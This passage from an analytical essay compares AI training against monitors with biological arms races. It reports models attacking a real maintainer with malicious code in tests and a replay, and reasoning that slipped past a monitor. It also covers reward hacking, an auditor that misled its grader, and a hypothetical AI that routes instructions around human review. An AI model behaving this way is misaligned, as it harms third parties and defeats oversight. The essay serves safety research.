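| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
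| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low attack rate isn't necessarily a sign of good values. GPT-5.5 mainly cited obstacles to attacking, so it might attack if attacking were easier, and OpenAI's later, more capable models did attack more. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often in longer ones. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) rarely attacked and mostly objected to the attack itself. Better values would lead to such objections, but a model that wanted to please a grader would also have good reason to write them.

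The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the fall.

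We can use the formula for *a* and *u* to estimate how much suspicion this would take. Suppose a newer model never attacks when it suspects an alignment test, and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, like Mythos 5. If it suspected a test in 70% of runs, it would still attack in 18%. To match Opus 5's rate of 1%, it would have to suspect a test in more than 98% of runs, and to match Mythos 5.1's rate, in about 99.5%. Stated suspicion could therefore explain the whole fall only if it occurred in nearly every run. Unstated suspicion could make up the difference, and there is some evidence that models have it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that, in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, Opus 4.8's activations showed signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned.

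A model that thinks its target is simulated may conclude that an attack would hurt nobody, while a model that thinks someone is testing its alignment has a reason to hold back. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it attacked in 32%. Its attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, while the newer Claude models' rates may understate how often they would.

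Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original incident in simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to make clearer that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. When asked about the situation after about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue instead, even after 16 edits it carried on with the attack in every run. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

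A tester who only asked Mythos 5 about its values would have been reassured. The model had evidently learned to give the right answers to direct questions, where graders can check them most easily. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks, but they lack the information about Mythos 5's training needed to test this.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which almost never attacked in the 100 invented challenges, frequently continued the attack in the replay. The results aren't directly comparable, because the replay began with an attack under way and counted preparations as well as attempts. Still, models whose values held in every setting should have stopped here too. Perhaps they recognised the invented challenges as tests more easily than the replay of real events, or perhaps a model finds it harder to abandon a plan than to reject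 one at the start. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but it also wrote more often that it might be in an alignment test, which Järviniemi and colleagues think may partly explain its restraint.

Mythos 5's reasoning shows another way for bad behaviour to get past a monitor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave invalid reasons for doubting it. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason across the models, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training for task completion favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them continue. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made the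 attack look legitimate. Such misleading reasoning could arise even if nobody penalises a model for what it writes.

Experiments on the newer Claude models could further separate the explanations. Researchers can suppress a concept in a model by changing its activations while it runs. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Researchers could similarly suppress a newer model's suspicion that it is in an alignment test, then repeat the 100 challenges. If attacks rose towards 60%, that would suggest the model had attacked rarely because it recognised the tests. If attacks stayed rare, the model might have better values, or it might still expect its graders to reward staying within scope. Teaching two copies of the model opposite beliefs about what graders reward,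 as in the o3 experiment, would help to show which.

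## Which conditions of a biological race hold in training

Of the six cases, only cuckoos and their hosts meet all the conditions for a biological arms race. In the others, people set the detector and decide when to change it, and a deceiver's success depends little or not at all on how common it is. Probes that researchers updated during training have their own row in the table because they led to different results from fixed probes.

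| Case | Source of variation | Does the detector respond? | Frequency dependence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoos and hosts | Mutation | Yes, by evolving and learning | Yes | Close mimicry with some hosts, varied eggs or acceptance with others |
| Pathogens and laboratory tests | Mutation | After some years, by redesign | Weak | Strains that lack the tested feature spread |
| Ofria's digital organisms | Copying errors | Yes, Ofria redesigned it twice | None | Organisms evaded two versions and failed against the third |
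| Coding agent and reasoning monitor | Answers the agent writes | No | None | More honest work, plus cheats that the monitor missed |
| Llama and a fixed probe | A fixed set of answers (DPO) or the model's own (GRPO) | No | None | Mostly honest, but mostly undetected lies when GRPO met poor detection and a weak KL penalty |
| Models and probes updated at every step | Answers the model writes | Yes, at every step | None | Less harmful or more honest, and new probes still worked |
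| Claude models and simulated attacks | Answers the model writes, and what it knows about tests | Between models | Unknown | Far fewer attacks in tests, for disputed reasons |

No single condition predicts the outcomes in the last column. Models evaded some fixed detectors and some redesigned ones, but training with either a good fixed probe or a continually updated one left models more honest.

### What the Price equation can and can't settle

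Variation and inheritance are the conditions that training meets most clearly, and the Price equation makes this precise. Biologists usually write it, as in *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), in the form

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

where *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of descendants per ancestor, and a bar marks an average. Dividing by average fitness, and writing ω for *w* / *w̄* and *s* for the trait, gives the version that Soubki and colleagues derived for RL. The derivation takes two lines. After a training step, the average trait is E[ω(*s* + Δ*s*)], because ω converts the old probabilities into the new ones. Subtracting the old average, E[*s*], leaves E[ω*s*] − E[*s*] + E[ωΔ*s*], and since ω averages 1, the first two terms are the covariance.

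According to *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018), the Price equation needs only an ancestor population, a descendant population, a trait value for every member of both, and a rule that assigns each descendant to an ancestor. It doesn't require genes or reproduction, and George Price thought that selection could apply to collections of inanimate objects. A model's possible answers before and after an update meet the equation's requirements.

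Soubki and colleagues checked that the equation also works with a sample of a language model's possible answers, since nobody can list them all. In their experiment with suggested answers, they predicted the change in how far a wrong suggestion swayed the model, on a scale where 1 means it always did. By the end of training, the prediction was within 0.033 of the measured change. They also tracked 15 internal features of a second small model as it learned to solve word problems, and the predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

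The equation can separate two traits that a developer might confuse, deception and detected deception. In the earlier example, 60% of the model's answers are honest attempts that score 0.4 on average, 30% are crude cheats whose score the monitor reduces to 0, and 10% are subtle cheats that score 1. If each kind of answer grows in proportion to its score, one round of training makes deception rarer overall, lowering the share of all cheats by 11 percentage points, but raises the share of subtle, undetected cheats by 19 points.

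In the next round, the share of all cheats rises again, from 29% to 51%. The monitor and the rewards are the same, but the covariance between cheating and success has changed sign because no crude cheats remain to lower it. A developer who extrapolated from the first round would have predicted another fall. *On mathematical theory of selection* (2008) explains the general reason, which is that the Price equation is a mathematical identity and so can't by itself predict how a population will change. Soubki and colleagues accept this limit and describe their result as a way to account for changes in traits, not to forecast them.

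### One set of weights

The toy policy that Soubki and colleagues trained shows what pure selection would look like. It has 512 prompts, each with its own list of 16 scored actions, and an update changes the scores only for prompts in the current batch. If a developer penalised a lie told in response to one prompt, the policy would still tell the same lie in response to the next.

A language model answers every prompt with the same weights, so an update based on a few answers affects many others, which can help the developer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception. Each agent repeatedly trained a target model for about 30 minutes and tried to improve its scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also improved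 results on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvement should have disappeared in these checks if penalties always led models to evade the measure used. But the study covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure, so a kind of deception that existing benchmarks don't measure could have survived.

The spread can also do harm. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards made it much more inclined to follow its grader on neutral questions of coding style. Soubki and colleagues point out a similar effect in animals. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

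Gradient updates use more information from each failure than breeding does. When a host throws out a cuckoo's egg, the cuckoo lineage loses that egg but gets no information about what was wrong with it. When a monitor penalises an answer, the training program calculates how to change each trainable weight to make that answer less likely. This also makes similar answers less likely, including some the model has never written, and makes other answers more likely. The requirement for variation is therefore slightly looser in training. Training can't directly reward a hidden cheat that the model never produces, but rewarding something similar may make one appear. It may equally make honest answers appear where the model has never given any.

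The model's aim in giving a rewarded answer also matters. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" for any internal pattern that helps predict a model's decisions. Training favours a pattern to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, but the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was before training. So if honesty and grader-pleasing lead to the same rewarded answers, whichever was more common at the start will probably remain so.

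### Why varied training may favour grader-pleasing

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues try to quantify the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, using a framework they call Trait Selection Decomposition. The Price equation starts from the change in each answer's probability, whereas they want to know which features of training caused that change. If they can attribute a rise in deception to a particular pressure, a developer could remove that pressure instead of penalising the deception. They report that the framework held up in tests on several RL pipelines and models.

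The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, however rare it was at the start.

An example with invented numbers shows why this might happen. Suppose that training consists of 1,000 updates, split evenly among the environments, and that each update multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.01. A trick that works in only one environment benefits only from the updates there. Suppose also that the general strategy "work out what the grader wants" benefits fully from every update. With two environments, each trick gets 500 updates and the general strategy gets 1,000, so the general strategy gains on each trick by a factor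 of 1.01^500, or about 145. With ten environments, the factor is 1.01^900, or about 7,700. A general strategy that started out 1,000 times rarer than each trick would still be rarer after training on two environments, but several times more common after training on ten.

In practice, what a model learns in one environment carries over only partly to another, so these factors are too large. The prediction fits the difference between o3 and Olmo 3, though those models also differed in many other ways.

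If the prediction is right, a developer who adds more kinds of task to catch more kinds of cheating may also strengthen the model's habit of looking for the grader. But honesty is also a general strategy, and variety would strengthen it in the same way if it earned about as much reward in each environment. The effect of variety therefore depends heavily on how many tasks reward deception.

### Fixed, redesigned and jointly trained detectors

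When the detector is fixed, as it was in the laboratory tests, an evasion whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks can spread until somebody intervenes. Redesigning the detector restarts the process. Ofria's organisms had evolved around his first test by the time he replaced it, so he applied the second test to a population that had already changed.

Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, are the clearest engineered example of a race in which both sides change. A generator network turns random numbers into, say, pictures of faces. A discriminator network receives real photographs and generated pictures and estimates the probability *D* that each one is real. Training alternates between them. The discriminator adjusts its weights to increase

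E[log *D*(real picture)] + E[log(1 − *D*(generated picture))]

and the generator adjusts its own weights to reduce it. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator assigns a picture *x* the value

*D*(*x*) = *p*_real(*x*) / [*p*_real(*x*) + *p*_generated(*x*)]

The discriminator gives 0.75 to a picture that is three times as likely to come from the real set as from the generator. In theory, the race ends when the generator produces every picture exactly as often as it occurs in the real set. The discriminator then gives every picture 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

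Real training often stops short of that point. The generator may produce only a few pictures that currently pass, then switch to others once the discriminator learns to spot them, much as parasites keep evolving to match the most common hosts. If the discriminator gets far ahead, the generator may receive almost no useful signal. Similarly, in McLean and colleagues' model of predators and prey, selection weakened on both once one was far ahead.

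A race like this can end well for honesty, depending on what information the discriminator receives. Suppose it compares answers to a financial officer's question about whether anything unusual has happened. If it also receives the company's records, it can detect any answer that denies a recorded incident, so only a truthful answer will pass. If it receives only the answers, it can't distinguish a false "nothing unusual happened" from a true one given at another company, and a perfect lie can pass indefinitely.

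The discriminator has another advantage that AI developers often lack. Its examples are always correctly labelled as real or generated, because the training program supplies them. The probes that researchers updated at every step had labelled examples too. A developer faced with a new kind of lie has to recognise it before any detector can learn from it.

Training a detector can teach the detector itself to deceive. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and find hidden behaviours that the researchers had planted. They first rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were, and then for correctly identifying the planted behaviour. The auditor learned to mislead the model that graded it by manufacturing alarming results or stating conclusions it hadn't established.

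The reward that worked better compared two investigations of the same target. Training also had to include targets with nothing to find, because without them the auditor raised too many false alarms. In the best version, these harmless targets made up half of each batch. The trained auditor then scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and almost never accused a harmless target.

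The targets in this experiment didn't learn from the audits, so only the detector was under selection, whereas training a model against a fixed monitor puts only the model under selection. Rosu and Wang cite an earlier finding that current auditing systems largely fail against models specially trained to resist them. Nobody has yet shown how well the improved auditor would do if such models kept training against it.

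### Why rarity doesn't protect a cheat, or limit it

Frequency dependence can keep two strategies in balance, as it does in house sparrows. Dingemanse (2026), in *Multivariate social strategies buffer the fitness consequences of phenotype–environment mismatches*, studied sparrows that either search for food or exploit what others find. Exploiters do well among many searchers but find little food among other exploiters, so neither tactic takes over. The population was already close to the mix of tactics that gave the highest fitness.

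A monitor with a fixed rule gives a cheat the same score however common it becomes. A cheat that escapes detection and outscores honest work will therefore keep doing so as it spreads. Cuckoos, by contrast, face stricter hosts as they become more common.

GRPO might seem to introduce the missing dependence, because it scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Soubki and colleagues give the formula as

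advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Suppose one of eight answers is an undetected cheat that earns 1 and the other seven are failed honest attempts that earn 0. The cheat's advantage is 2.65 and each honest attempt's is −0.38. If seven of the eight are cheats, each has an advantage of 0.38 and the honest attempt has −2.65. Training therefore reinforces each cheat more strongly when cheats are rare than when they are common.

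But a cheat never drops in the ranking, because the formula subtracts the same number from every reward in the group and divides the results by the same positive number. The gap between a cheat and a failed honest attempt is 3.02 in both groups. If all eight answers are cheats, each has an advantage of zero and the group doesn't push the model toward or away from cheating, so training doesn't correct a takeover that is already complete.

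If developers adjust their auditing to how much cheating they catch, the reward for cheating again depends on how common it is, as with frequency dependence in biology. Suppose an audit always exposes cheating. A cheating answer gets a reward of 0 if audited and 1 if not, while an honest answer gets 0.4 on average. Cheating then has the higher average reward as long as developers audit fewer than 60% of answers. A developer might audit twice the share of answers that recently turned out to be cheating, so that 10% cheating leads to 20% auditing. Cheating then increases when it is below 30% of answers and decreases when it is above. The developer ends up auditing 60% of answers indefinitely, and the model still cheats 30% of the time.

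A developer who consistently audited 70% of transcripts from the start would push cheating towards zero. That would be hard to keep up, because checking most transcripts looks wasteful when hardly any contain cheating. Host birds accept doubtful eggs when cuckoos are rare for the same reason. Delays could make things worse. If the developer sets the audit rate using last quarter's results, cheating and auditing may rise and fall in turn, as the egg colours did in the model of the rufescent prinia.

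All this assumes that audits recognise cheats. If they miss subtle cheats, the developer will catch fewer as these replace crude ones, and so will audit less just as undetected cheating becomes common.

### What developers can do that host birds can't

A host bird sees only the outside of an egg, but a developer can read a model's activations and even freeze part of the model during training. Soubki and colleagues measured internal features at the model's twelfth layer and let training alter only the layers after it. Any given text therefore produced the same reading at that layer before and after training, so the average reading could change only if the model wrote different texts. This solves the problem of probes drifting out of date. However, the team notes that freezing so much of a model may be impractical in real training. Freezing also wouldn't stop a model from learning to write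 lies that produce innocent-looking readings, as Llama did when the probe was applied to a frozen copy of it. The team also followed only 15 of 32,768 features, chosen partly for their connection with reward, and someone looking for deception would have to know which features to choose.

Developers can also return to an earlier checkpoint and run training both with and without the penalty, as a test of the growth reading requires. This advantage has no counterpart in nature. Swedish doctors couldn't go back to 2002 and see what would have happened with a different chlamydia test. But one pair of runs isn't enough, because runs differ by chance, and repeating an expensive run several times may cost more than most developers will pay. Every new run also starts with whatever the model had learned by the checkpoint, including any ability to recognise tests.

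Using a held-out detector also makes it less held-out. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, treat selection as a form of learning, in which a population accumulates information about its environment as better-adapted types become more common. When a developer uses a detector to choose which training runs to keep, the detector is part of those runs' environment, so selection can accumulate information about it. Each pass or fail can carry at most one bit of information, but 20 of them could in principle single out one variant among about a million.

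To see how the leak works, suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best held-out score. Each score is the sum of the version's true honesty and the detector's error, which vary independently across versions with the same standard deviation. On average, the winner will score about 2.6 of those standard deviations above the mean. Half of that lead is real honesty and half is error in its favour. Selection helped, because the winner is more honest than a typical version. But the developer would think it twice as far above average as it is, and only a detector that played no part in the choice could correct this overestimate.

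The error builds up only if later models inherit it. If the winner was lucky with the test questions, new questions will remove the error. But if it tells a kind of lie that the detector misses, the next model may inherit the habit, especially if it learns from the winner's outputs. Ten rounds of choosing the best of 20 models, with each round starting from the last winner and adding the same amount of new variation, would produce about 13 units of real honesty and 13 of undetected error.

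A developer can slow this down by rarely consulting the held-out detector, replacing it between projects, and keeping another one for a final decision. If a model fails that final test, releasing it anyway would make the test pointless, but changing the training until a model passes would make the test another means of selection. Selection through a developer's choices is still much slower than training directly on the detector's scores, since a developer makes perhaps dozens of such choices and a training run makes a great many updates.

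### Removing the incentive

Ofria's final fix can be read as removing the benefit of deception. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* argues that the organisms had nothing to gain by faking a test because they no longer had a more permissive place to return to.

Developers can do the same when they know exactly what they want to measure. OpenAI fixed its coding environment so that two hacks no longer earned any reward. But many tasks still reward some form of cheating. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that, to score well, current AI systems routinely write the expected test results into their code, train on test data or play down problems.

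A different approach, inoculation prompting, leaves the reward in place but aims to change what the model learns from earning it. During training, the developer tells the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable. Hacking then counts as following instructions, so developers hope that rewarding it will not also teach the model to deceive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that this could let a well-intentioned model score almost as well as one that pursues reward.

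The method depends on the model learning the intended lesson. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that the method might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to certain features of the training environment, and that nobody can yet predict which will happen. A proposal to remove general knowledge about graders from a model's training data raises a similar worry. Models currently tend to meet the literal requirements of automated graders, but try somewhat harder to understand what people mean. A model that couldn't tell the two situations apart might start to treat people like automated graders. Puria doesn't expect this but offers it as an example of how an intervention on motives could go wrong.

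A commenter on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* proposes rewarding a good result only when principled reasoning led to it. That would remove the incentive to cheat if the developer could recognise principled reasoning. If the developer couldn't, the proposal would be another penalty on what the model writes, which can go wrong, as it did with OpenAI's coding agent.

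### Foresight and general skill

A language model may have read about monitoring before it is first monitored, so it could produce an evasive answer at the first attempt. A cuckoo lineage can't prepare for a defence that its hosts haven't evolved yet, and it improves only after many of its eggs have failed. This advantage of models weakens the protection that comes from testing for two things at once. A bacterium needs two rare mutations to escape a test with two targets, but a model that knows about both detectors can write a single answer that evades both.

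A model also influences its own variation, whereas cuckoos don't choose their mutations. The model's policy determines which answers it tries, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that only those answers are scored.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks general skill is the deeper problem, which he calls *deep deceptiveness*. In his invented example, an AI plans biology experiments for a human-run laboratory. Its developers have trained it until it shuts down any thought of deceiving them. The AI notices that long sets of instructions lead to long delays. This happens because the operators stop to review the instructions, but the AI's training blocks it from thinking about getting around a review.

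The AI's general problem-solving habits still work. One part of the system detects that another keeps stalling and tries a method that has often helped before, translating the problem into abstract form and solving it there. It represents the laboratory and its operators as points in a network, with a number for how carefully each operator checks. The search finds that the AI should wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests first. Translated back, this is a plan for getting instructions past the people who were supposed to read them, although no step in producing it looked like deception.

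Soares admits that the details are fanciful, but he argues that each habit in the story is useful for honest work, so developers can't train it away without making the AI less capable. As long as deceiving the operators would help the AI with its task, a more capable system will have more ways to discover this. He also concludes that early success is weak evidence, because an AI may seem easy to make honest before it has learned to combine its skills in this way.

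Some evidence supports the milder part of this claim. Ofria's organisms deceived him without having any thoughts, and Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way to the convenient conclusion that its target was simulated. A detector for deceptive intentions would have found none in the organisms and might have found none in the model. But this evidence doesn't show that training against deception must fail once models become capable enough.

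*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* probably gives the best reply. An AI able to find the plan in Soares's story should also be able to notice that the plan would mislead people. If the AI had the goal of not deceiving people, rather than just being trained to avoid the thought of it, its general skill would serve that goal too. It would then get better at catching its own accidental deceptions as it became more capable. The essay acknowledges that such goals are a small target, which developers can't hit just by steering away from visibly bad behaviour. The hope is that developers will learn to find and adjust a model's goals directly, which nobody can yet do reliably. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) still lists whether training against misaligned preferences will fail as one of the group's central questions.

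Soares himself suggests another way to avoid the problem, which is to arrange things so that deception wouldn't help the AI. In principle, this is more robust than any detector, because even a generally skilled AI can't discover an advantage that doesn't exist. But it requires developers to get the rewards right for every task, including those where they can't check the answer.

### Is evolution the right comparison at all?

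The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that we can learn very little from evolution about how AI training will turn out. Evolution shaped human brains only indirectly, through genes that specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each brain then learned from its own experience. Gradient training adjusts a model's connections directly, so Pope compares it to learning within a lifetime. On this view, we shouldn't expect training to produce models that don't care about what it rewards just because evolution produced people who don't care about spreading their genes. Evolution couldn't reward our ancestors for pursuing genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it, whereas developers can reward a model for the behaviour they want.

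Pope's objection is strong against arguments that take a particular result of human evolution and predict the same for AI. It is weaker against the claim that penalties favour undetected deception, which doesn't need two levels of learning, only that some answers escape detection, receive more reward and become more likely as a result. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) distinguishes a general theory of selection from a model of how a particular system changes over time, and argues that the equation's critics confuse the two. Pope's objection concerns what carries over from one particular system to another, whereas the general theory applies to both. It also applies to learning without evolution, as when a child who is punished only for the lies that are found out may learn to lie better.

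The objection does undermine predictions about how quickly or inevitably the result will follow. Birds had to wait for mutations, and hosts accepted or rejected each cuckoo egg as a whole. Gradient training on examples from a few tasks can make a model more honest across many, but it can also make the model more evasive just as quickly.

Pope's distinction also shows that the comparison with evolution fits best when developers compare finished models and keep the training recipe that produced the best one. They are then selecting a learning process by its results, without adjusting what any model learned, which is roughly what evolution did to brains. Developers do this far more slowly than they train any single model, and they often use the same few tests each time.
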